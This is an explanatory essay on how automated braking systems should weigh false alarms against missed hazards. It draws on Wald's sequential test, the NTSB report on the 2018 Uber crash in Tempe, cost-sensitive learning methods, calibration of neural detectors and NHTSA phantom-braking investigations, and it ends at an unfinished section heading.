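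The timing of an alert also works like a cut-off. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones (2007) explains that an early collision warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the hazard has since stopped being a threat. As a compromise, Jones tested a mild early alert showing where the hazard was, followed by a more serious late one, in a driving simulator. Drivers with this system avoided hazards more effectively than drivers who received no early alert.

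### Looking again

A car that brakes automatically faces the same choice about timing. If it waits, a plastic bag in its path may blow away, or a second sensor reading may show that the first was wrong.

Suppose the car in the invented example brakes only if a second reading also flags the shape. If the errors in the two readings are independent, false alarms fall from 9,999 to 100, while missed obstacles rise from one to two. A shape flagged twice has a 49.5% probability of being real, far above both thresholds.

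But errors in successive readings are seldom independent. Steam that reflects radar now will probably still reflect it a tenth of a second later. If half the false alarms come from things that trigger the sensor every time, about 5,050 false alarms remain after the second reading, and the probability of a real hazard rises to only 1.9%. With a car close behind, that is still too low to justify braking. A different type of sensor may help more than another reading from the same one.

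A tester can decide how many readings to take as the evidence comes in, rather than in advance. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald and others developed tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Statistics* explains Wald's version, the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio of everything observed so far and compares it with two boundaries. The tester concludes that the hazard is real if the ratio is at or above the upper boundary, concludes that it isn't if the ratio is at or below the lower one, and otherwise takes another observation.

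For a test that should miss 1% of hazards and flag 0.1% of harmless shapes, the boundaries on the likelihood ratio are roughly 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 and 0.01 / 0.999 = 0.01. Suppose each scan shows an obstacle 80% of the time when one is there and 20% of the time when it isn't, and the scans are independent. A scan that shows an obstacle multiplies the likelihood ratio by four, and any other scan divides it by four. The car would brake once the scans showing an obstacle outnumbered the others by five, and dismiss the shape once the others outnumbered them by four. The test takes many scans only when the results are mixed.

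According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, this test needs on average about a third to a half as many observations as a fixed-length test with the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other sequential test with error rates at least as low needs fewer on average.

That proof counts observations, as if each one cost the same. For a car closing on an obstacle, the first few looks cost almost nothing and the later ones can cost a life. At 44 mph, a car covers about 20 metres in one second, and it needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is hard braking. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the result for an obstacle 40 metres ahead depends on how long the car waits:

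| Time spent looking before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops with 12 metres to spare |
| 0.6 seconds | Stops just short |
| 1 second | Hits the obstacle at about 23 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits it at about 35 mph |
| 2 seconds | Hits it at almost full speed |

The car in the running example is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 31 mph, and can stop in 14 metres. With the shape 40 metres ahead, it has about 1.9 seconds to collect evidence before it must brake. Driving more slowly or easing off the accelerator while collecting evidence gives a car more time.

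A deadline also changes when the car should act. Early on, it can look again even if the probability of a hazard is above 0.2%, because it loses little by waiting and may avoid a needless stop. At the last moment when full braking would still prevent a collision, it should brake on the empty road if the probability is above 0.2%. Wald's two boundaries therefore have to move closer together as the obstacle approaches, until they meet when the car can no longer wait for another look. After that point, braking can only soften the impact. Because it prevents less harm, the threshold starts to rise, but a softer impact can still be well worth the risk of a false alarm.

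### The Tempe crash

In 2018, a test car's software waited before responding to an emergency, partly because its developers were worried about false alarms. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, the car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

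The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the collision. This timeline comes from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
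|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
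| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | Operator takes the steering wheel |

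The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route, not because of the pedestrian.

The sensors detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away, so Uber's software had more than four seconds of observations before it recognised an emergency. But whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after tracking her consistently as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Waiting did little to improve the software's predictions because it did not accumulate evidence from one observation to the next, as Wald's test does.

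### One second without braking

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. It defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. During this delay, called "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

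Uber told NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the investigators do not say how many of these collisions followed needless braking. NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system, where errors are expected.

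After that second, the software would brake up to its limits if braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

These rules worked badly together. The software declared an emergency only when its maximum permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. A second later, the car would be closer and need to brake even harder. Unless the other party moved away or the alarm turned out to be false, the software would calculate that it could not prevent the collision, so it would not brake hard. In a real emergency, the design relied almost entirely on the operator.

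In Tempe, the one-second delay probably made less difference than it seems. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. By a rough calculation, if the software had started braking immediately but kept its limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at less than 25 mph. Removing the delay would have helped much more if Uber had also loosened the braking limit, and most of all if the software had recognised the danger earlier.

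### Two missing backups

The car came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

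Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, with 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so 17 is probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

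The operator was the remaining backup. Records show that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and operator supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

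Relying on one person would have been a poor plan even if the operator had not been using a phone. The NTSB cites research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation and are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. A low base rate therefore makes the human backup less reliable, in addition to making most alarms false. Uber originally put two people in each car but switched to one about five months before the crash. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

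### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had made several changes to the software:

- It shortened the one-second suppression and then removed it.
- The car now braked hard even if this could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- Braking could build up four times as quickly.
- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

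Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on as well. Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the developers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

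Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. But by then its cars were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 metres, less than a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph. The software has more time to assess a hazard and needless braking is less dangerous, so the result doesn't show that Uber could have safely removed the suppression at the speeds it used in Tempe.

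The crash shows that a crude fix for false alarms can create misses. Uber applied the same delay to every emergency, although emergencies are when a second's delay does the most harm. The crash had too many causes to show that suppressing false alarms is always wrong, or that an automated car should brake at every faint sign.

A car that needs another second to check a hazard can brake moderately in the meantime. At 44 mph, braking at 3 m/s² during that second and at 7 m/s² afterwards would stop it about 9 metres sooner than holding its speed for the second and then braking at 7 m/s². If the alarm turned out to be false, the car would have slowed by about 7 mph.

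## How should unequal costs enter a system that learns from data?

Engineers wrote the rule for Uber's one-second delay by hand. The software that judges a faint shape in the lane is usually a model that a learning algorithm has fitted to recorded examples, which people have labelled as hazards or as harmless. Most such algorithms treat every mistake as equally bad unless someone intervenes.

To account for unequal costs, designers can leave the training alone and compare the model's probability with the action threshold from the cost table. Or they can change the training, by giving real hazards more weight or removing some of the harmless examples, so that the model itself is biased towards braking.

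### One harmless example in 495

An ordinary classifier answers "hazard" when it rates a hazard more likely than not, so its threshold is 50%. Elkan proved how to alter the training data so that the same algorithm acts at a different threshold. To make a learner with threshold p0 behave as if its threshold were p*, multiply the number of harmless examples by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p0) / p0]

When p0 is 50%, the second factor is 1. For the empty-road threshold of about 0.2%, the first factor is 2 / 990, so the designers keep one harmless example in 495. If their data contain 100 real obstacles and 999,900 harmless shapes, they keep all the obstacles and about 2,020 of the harmless shapes.

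This works because thinning out the harmless examples at random multiplies the odds of a hazard by 495 for every kind of shape. If low grey shapes were real hazards at odds of 1 to 495 in the original data, they are real hazards half the time in the thinned data, which is the point at which the learner switches its answer.

The thinning has to be random, because discarding mostly pictures of steam would teach the model that steam is rarer than it is. Even random thinning discards nearly a million harmless examples that could have taught the model what steam looks like. If the algorithm accepts weights, designers can instead keep every example and give each harmless one a weight of 1/495. They could also copy each hazard 495 times, but Ling and Sheng report that duplicates lead to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of the copied examples that don't recur on the road.

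A model trained on thinned data gives a 50% probability to a shape whose true probability is 0.2%. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* calls this effect warping. Designers who forget it and apply the 0.2% threshold to the model's output count the costs twice, because the thinning already accounts for them. Their car brakes once the true probability reaches about 0.0004% (odds of 1 to 495 × 495).

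Another of Elkan's theorems corrects this warping by multiplying the model's odds by the odds of a hazard on the road and dividing by the odds of a hazard in the training data. If half the shapes on the test track were real obstacles but only one in 10,000 on the road is, the correction turns a probability of 99% into about 1%. It assumes that only the proportion of real obstacles has changed, and that real obstacles and harmless shapes each look the same on the road as they did on the track.

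### Should designers change the training at all?

Elkan advises training on the data as they come and applying the costs when making the decision. Rebalancing the data has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, apart from shifting the decision threshold. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced*, Maloof found the same thing experimentally: resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the cost table all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. Moving the threshold takes the least work of the three, and the car can do it immediately when another vehicle closes in from behind.

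The advice has an exception for some decision-tree programs that simplify the finished tree. When hazards are rare, they may reduce it to a single rule that labels everything harmless. Elkan therefore favours little or no simplification, with some smoothing of the probabilities.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, raise a deeper objection to moving the threshold. They prove that, with enough data, this method is optimal if the model can represent the true relationship. But a model that is too simple can't be accurate everywhere, and where it most needs to be accurate depends on the costs. In their example, a straight line has to separate two overlapping clouds of points. As one error becomes more costly, the best line rotates, and the best lines for the two most extreme cost ratios are at right angles. Moving the threshold shifts the line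 but can't rotate it, so they prefer weighted training for such models. The objection probably matters less for a large neural network than for a small model on a cheap sensor.

Weighting errors by cost can also produce too many false alarms. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) tested weighting on simulated robots in cluttered scenes, using 600 runs cut into 60,114 short windows, of which 1,341 involved a collision. The baseline model detected 85.0% of the collision windows. Detection rose to 96.6% with fixed cost weights and to 98.4% with weights that adapted during training, but these two models also flagged 41.3% and 79.9% of harmless windows, respectively.

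By a rough calculation from those rates, the adaptive weights added about 800 false alarms for each extra collision window they caught, while the running example's costs would justify at most 495. The calculation ignores any near-misses that the adaptive weights also caught, but the study recommends the fixed weights for most uses.

### MetaCost and tuned thresholds

MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos introduced in 1999, accounts for unequal costs by changing the training labels. It trains many versions of a model on random resamples of the data and uses their votes to estimate the probability that each training example is a hazard. It gives each example the label with the lower expected cost, then trains one ordinary model on the new labels. With the running example's costs, it would relabel a plastic bag as a hazard if the estimated probability that it was one were above 0.2%.

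Designers can wrap this procedure around any learning algorithm without knowing how the algorithm works. According to the University of Waikato's *Metacost*, the guide to one implementation, the results should be similar to those from averaging many models and applying the costs when making each decision. But MetaCost produces a single model, which runs fast and may be easier to interpret.

MetaCost depends on the share of yes votes being an accurate probability, which is hard to achieve when costs are very unequal. If a hundred models each vote on whether a shape is a hazard, the lowest probability above zero they can give is 1%, five times the empty-road threshold. If none of them votes yes, MetaCost would treat the shape as certainly harmless.

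Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, compared MetaCost with a simpler method, which tries many thresholds on examples held back from training and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The tuned threshold did better than MetaCost on nine of 12 data sets in their main experiment, and better than the formula's threshold on nine of 12 in another. The formula's threshold is the best possible if the probabilities are exact, so the second result suggests the models' probabilities were wrong. Tuning a threshold only requires that the model rank the examples correctly.

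Those experiments used cost ratios of up to 20 to 1 on small data sets. At 495 to 1, the best threshold depends on a handful of missed hazards, and the held-back data may contain too few of them to locate it. In *THORS*, Tian and Zhang (2018) derive limits on how far the true error rates may be from the measured ones. By their formula, if the chosen threshold misses one of 100 held-back hazards, there is at least a 96% chance that the true miss rate is below 5%, but the chance that it is below 1% may be as low as 26%.

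### When every case has its own cost

A single cost table treats all misses alike, but hitting a cyclist at 60 km/h is worse than hitting a dog at 20. In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001), Zadrozny and Elkan deal with costs that vary from case to case and are not known in advance. Their test data come from a charity that mails requests for donations. If a letter costs $0.68 and a person's donation would probably be $10, the charity should write when the probability of a donation is above 6.8%. If the donation would probably be $50, the threshold is 1.4%, so the charity has to estimate the amount as well as the probability.

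A charity knows donation amounts only for people who gave, and those people may differ from the rest. Zadrozny and Elkan correct for this with a method from the economist James Heckman, and report better results than MetaCost's. A carmaker has a similar problem because records of how badly people were hurt cover only the crashes that happened, not those that drivers avoided.

Designers can also train a system with costs that vary from case to case. Scott (2011), in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, proves that for several common training objectives, weighted by these costs, the expected cost of the decisions approaches its minimum as the objective approaches its own. The proof does not depend on the costs being accurate, so a model trained on bad estimates of injury will minimize the wrong total.

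### Choosing a detector before the costs are known

Designers often have to choose a detector before anyone has settled the costs. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, offer a graph for this purpose. Its horizontal axis combines the base rate p, the extra cost of a miss M and the extra cost of a false alarm F in one number:

x = p × M / [p × M + (1 − p) × F]

The vertical axis shows expected cost as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong. A detector that misses a share m of hazards and flags a share f of harmless shapes has a cost of m × x + f × (1 − x), which plots as a straight line from f on the left to m on the right. Never braking gives a line that rises from 0 to 1, and always braking gives a line that falls from 1 to 0. The detector is worth having only where its line is below both.

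The invented detector misses 1% of obstacles and flags 1% of harmless shapes, so its line is flat at 1% and it is useful when x is between 1% and 99%. On the empty road, x is about 4.7%, which is within that range. With a car close behind, x falls to 0.25%, which is below it, so never braking had a lower expected cost there.

Such failures are easy to overlook in a table of results. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated some of Domingos's tests on a data set of sonar echoes, using decision trees trained on resampled data. At two of the four cost ratios, a policy that ignored the data did better than every tree.

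Cost curves have limits too. They assume that all misses cost the same and that hazards look the same whatever the base rate, and they show relative costs rather than totals.

Another of Drummond and Holte's graphs shows that the correct threshold can give poor results. They used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each piece of evidence as independent, with the threshold that the costs and base rate called for. When x was below 20% or above 70%, it did considerably worse than a policy that ignored the data. Elkan explains that this happens because naive Bayes gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, even though it usually ranks cases correctly.

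### A correct formula with a wrong probability

Deep neural networks can have the same fault. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of how infrared cameras detect people, cites Guo and colleagues' conclusion that these networks are systematically overconfident.

When hazards are rare, an overconfident detector is mostly too sure that shapes are harmless. Suppose a detector overstates its evidence by half, so that it raises all odds to the power of 1.5. A shape with true odds of 1 to 200, or about 0.5%, comes out at odds of 1 to 2,828, or about 0.035%. The car should brake for this shape on an empty road, where the threshold is 0.2%, but it drives on because the detector's estimate is too low. In effect, the car brakes only when the true probability is above 1.6%, eight times the threshold the designers intended.

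To measure calibration, testers sort a model's predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a well-trained model puts most cases in the highest-confidence bins, so the nearly empty low-confidence bins hardly affect the result. The paper uses bins with equal numbers of cases instead.

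Even so, an average can hide the errors that matter for braking. Suppose that among a million shapes, the system gives 10,000 a 0.1% probability of being an obstacle when the true probability is 0.5%. This adds only 0.004 percentage points to the calibration error, too little to notice. But 50 of those shapes are real obstacles, half of all the obstacles in the running example, and the car drives into them. Testers should therefore check calibration near the action threshold.

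The most common corrections are applied after training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-back data, before turning them into probabilities. Dividing by 1.5 would exactly correct the overconfident detector above. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a rising step function that maps each score to the frequency observed at that score. Neither method reorders the shapes, so neither helps a detector tell steam from a dog.

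*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) applies repairs of this kind to a model that predicts when another vehicle will change lanes. It favours them because engineers can use new data to update the calibration without retraining the model. The alternative is to build calibration into the training, but *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* cites a systematic study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which well-designed repairs after training could do better. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. It found that two training-time methods designed for two-dimensional images struggled to improve calibration, while repairs after training reduced overconfidence.

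The labels also determine which event a predicted probability refers to. *BADAS* (2025) traces many false alarms in collision prediction to training data in which a crash two lanes away counts the same as an imminent frontal collision. A model could be perfectly calibrated for imminent accidents anywhere in view and still badly overestimate the chance that its own car will hit something. The developers relabelled the major data sets and trained their model only on threats to the car carrying the camera. The model did substantially better than earlier academic methods and commercial warning systems at predicting collisions involving that car.

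### Counting caution three times

A driving system usually passes its estimates through several modules, and a different team may build each one. Suppose that the perception, prediction and planning teams each triple the odds of danger to be safe. Together they have multiplied the odds by 27. The car's nominal threshold is still 0.2%, but it now brakes when the true odds of danger are 1 to 13,365, a probability of about 0.0075%.

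The next table shows the effect on the empty road, using the invented detector, a million ambiguous shapes and 100 real obstacles.

| Modules that triple the odds | Threshold in effect | Real obstacles caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 95 | 1,480 | 8,600 |
| One | 0.07% | 97 | 3,100 | 10,000 |
| Two | 0.02% | 98 | 6,200 | 15,000 |
| Three | 0.0075% | 99 | 11,800 | 25,000 |

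The three adjustments catch four more obstacles and add more than 10,000 false alarms. The last threshold is also below the 0.01% base rate among these shapes, so the car would brake for any shape its sensors gave no information about.

Ling and Sheng note that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the base rate of hazards has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. Tripling the odds three times therefore has the same effect as raising the cost of a miss from 495 to 13,365 times that of a false alarm. If the company believed the higher ratio was right, it could write it in the cost table, where others could dispute it, but here nobody chose the ratio and no single team can see it.

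The remedy is for each module to report its estimate without a safety margin and for the designers to build in caution once, in the cost table. Estimates without margins are also easier to check. If a module assigns a 0.6% probability to each shape in a large group and only 0.2% of them turn out to be real, someone has added a margin.

Padding can correct the threshold in one situation and leave it wrong in another. The detector that overstates its evidence by half raised the effective threshold on the empty road to 1.6%. If three teams notice missed obstacles and each triples the odds, that threshold falls to 0.18%, almost exactly where it should be, so tests on empty roads would show no problem. But with another car close behind, the system would brake at about 1.3%, when the threshold should be 3.9%. Temperature scaling would have corrected the threshold in both situations.

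### When a margin is reasonable

Accurate estimates are hard to get in conditions that the training data don't cover. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors whose designers chose thresholds on familiar data and tested the detectors on other data. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of road images and tested it on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression improved a detector's calibration in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Neither approach guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions.

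Recalibration needs labelled examples from the new conditions, and nobody has any on the first foggy night with a new sensor. The detector that Oksuz and colleagues tested erred mostly by missing objects, so taking a detector's number at face value may lead a system to miss objects too. A safety margin is a reasonable stopgap until labelled examples are available.

Such a margin can be part of an honest estimate. Suppose the detector gives a shape in fog a probability of 0.1%, and its engineers think the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.5%. Expected cost depends only on the average of the two, 0.3%, so the car should brake on an empty road. *Query2Uncertainty* automatically makes a similar adjustment, changing its calibration according to how unfamiliar the input is. In its tests, this improved on ordinary recalibration methods in almost all cases.

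One team sets a margin of this kind for a named condition, based on how wrong the detector is likely to be, and removes it when data from that condition arrive, unlike padding added in every module. The margin can't help with an obstacle that the detector doesn't register at all, because there is no probability to raise, but driving more slowly in fog still helps.

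## What does unnecessary braking cost on the road?

In the running example, a false alarm costs 2 units on an empty road and 40 with a car close behind. Both figures are invented, though the second would be right if, say, one needless stop in 25 led to a collision as bad as a miss. Most evidence about the real cost comes from complaints about phantom braking, in which a car's software brakes without an obstacle ahead to explain it.

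NHTSA investigates complaints of unnecessary braking in stages. It opens a preliminary evaluation and may later upgrade it to an engineering analysis. FOX 5 DC's *US probing 295K Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking*, citing Reuters, reports that NHTSA must take this second step before it can demand a recall. Five of its investigations had very different outcomes.

| Case | Vehicles covered | Vehicles with reports | Crashes | Injury incidents | Last known step |
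|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 | Upgraded, October 2025 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 3.0 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,000 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Upgraded, January 2025 |
| Zoox automated vehicles | 258 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Closed after a recall, March 2025 |

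For Daimler and Honda, the crashes and injuries are allegations. For Zoox, NHTSA itself concluded that the vehicles had contributed to the collisions.

### Tesla

According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), Tesla drivers typically complained that their car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road, and saw no vehicle ahead that could have triggered the braking. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but noted that this did not rule out a defect.

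The complaints were about adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is a separate function in these cars. Since AEB and the driver are both backups, there is little reason for cruise control to brake hard on weak evidence.

Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link between unnecessary braking and the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem. Drivers reported 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

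### Daimler and Honda

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler's Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. One report, separate from the 24 crashes, involved a death, although the summary table lists one fatal incident and no deaths. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph.

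The larger Honda case began in February 2022 with 278 complaints to NHTSA and six reported crashes. By April 2024, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, and reports from Honda and other sources brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* gives the number of reports as 2,876, and TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars* gives the number of vehicles as 2,997,604.

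There were 46 more injury incidents than crashes, so at least 46 people must have alleged an injury without a crash, perhaps from the jolt. A cost table that includes only collisions would omit these injuries.

The second Honda case is smaller. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes three alleged crashes and two alleged injuries, though its table lists three injury incidents with eight people hurt. In both cases Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed either case.

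### Zoox

Zoox, which develops robotaxis, had the smallest fleet and the clearest link between braking and harm. NHTSA examined records of hard braking by the company's automated driving system and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four were with vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

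Zoox filed a recall in March 2025, admitting that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard" and may have wrongly anticipated collisions. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) gives the examples of a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox had updated the affected vehicles by November 7, 2024, and gave NHTSA data showing that the update had resolved the problem.

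### Why did some false alarms do more damage?

The danger of a rear-end collision depends heavily on how much speed the car loses. If the driver behind reacts after a delay and then brakes exactly as the car in front did, the gap between them shrinks by the delay multiplied by the speed lost.

| Speed lost by the car in front | Gap lost if the follower reacts in 1.5 seconds | Gap lost if the follower reacts in 3 seconds |
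|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 3 metres | 7 metres |
| 10 mph | 7 metres | 13 metres |
| 20 mph | 13 metres | 27 metres |
| 65 mph (a full stop) | 44 metres | 87 metres |

At 65 mph, a car following one second behind has a gap of about 29 metres. That is enough to avoid a collision in the slowdowns that Tesla drivers described, but only barely if the following driver is slow to react and the car ahead loses 20 mph. If the car ahead braked to a full stop, the following car would hit it even if its driver reacted in 1.5 seconds. Long braking is therefore much more dangerous than a brief dip in speed.

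Hard braking adds to the risk because the vehicle behind may be unable to brake as hard. A loaded truck needs more room to stop than a car, and a motorcyclist who brakes too hard may fall. Drivers also often start to slow because they can see trouble beyond the car in front, but phantom braking gives them no such warning because there is no hazard to see.

One Daimler report in 14 involved a crash, even though by this reasoning the trucks should have had fewer crashes per report than the Teslas. A typical false alarm slowed the trucks by only 5 mph, but a small number of long or hard activations could have caused most of the crashes. The type of vehicle also matters, because a car usually fares worse when it runs into a heavy truck than when it runs into another car. Truck operators may be less likely than Tesla owners to report a harmless slowdown, which would raise the share of reports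 that involve a crash.

In the Zoox case, who is behind the vehicle matters most. The running example's average of 9.6 units per false alarm assumes that a car is close behind one time in five, whatever the software does. If the software instead tends to brake falsely because a motorcyclist is approaching from behind, nearly every false alarm costs 40 units, and the right threshold rises from 1% to about 3.9%. A designer who measured how often traffic is close behind and how often false alarms occur, but not how often the two coincide, would then underestimate the cost of false alarms.

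The Tesla drivers could also end a false alarm themselves, which nobody in a driverless car can do. Even with a driver at the wheel, some emergency brakes may be difficult to override. In a 2024 letter to Honda, *Information Request ID EA24002-01*, NHTSA asked what overrides the braking and whether a driver must first release the accelerator completely. If so, a driver who is already pressing the pedal and instinctively presses harder will not release the brakes. NHTSA also asked how hard and how long the system can brake, and whether it can keep the brakes on after the car has stopped.

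### What complaints can't show

The number of crashes divided by the number of reports is not a reliable estimate of the risk from a false alarm. For the Daimler trucks, that ratio is 24 out of 347, or about 7%. If that were the risk, and each crash were as bad as a miss, the crashes alone would put the average false alarm at about 70 units in the running example.

But drivers are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. If every crash led to a report but only one in 100 harmless false alarms did, there would have been about 32,300 false alarms, with an average cost of about 0.7 units. The complaints are consistent with both estimates of the average cost, and the two invented costs, 2 and 40, lie between those estimates.

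The number of vehicles is also a poor guide to exposure, because long-haul trucks cover far more miles a year than family cars, and robotaxis spend much of the day in city traffic. The case summaries don't include the miles driven or the number of times the system braked correctly. Comparing cases per vehicle would mix up how often the software makes mistakes with how much the vehicles drive.

Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA noted that Tesla complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and related media stories. Honda complaints rose from 278 to 1,294 while the investigation was public, but NHTSA also added newer cars to the investigation, so the problem didn't necessarily get worse. Fewer Tesla complaints may likewise mean that the updates worked, owners lost interest, or both.

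Complaints rarely prove why a car braked. A driver who sees no obstacle may have missed one, and a car hit from behind may have braked for a good reason. NHTSA therefore asked Honda for the records of braking events stored in the cars, including which system started each one and how hard the car braked. It also asked for any requirements Honda had set for the false-alarm rate and the ROC curve. With both, investigators could start to tell a badly chosen threshold from a poor detector.

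One comparison in the Daimler case avoids some of these problems. The trucks used four AEB systems. The three versions of Detroit Assurance failed at similar rates, while the fourth system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same models and model years. Publicity and driving conditions should be fairly similar for all four, so the difference probably comes from the systems. This doesn't show that OnGuard is better overall, because the claims do not include misses.

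### How many crashes does AEB prevent?

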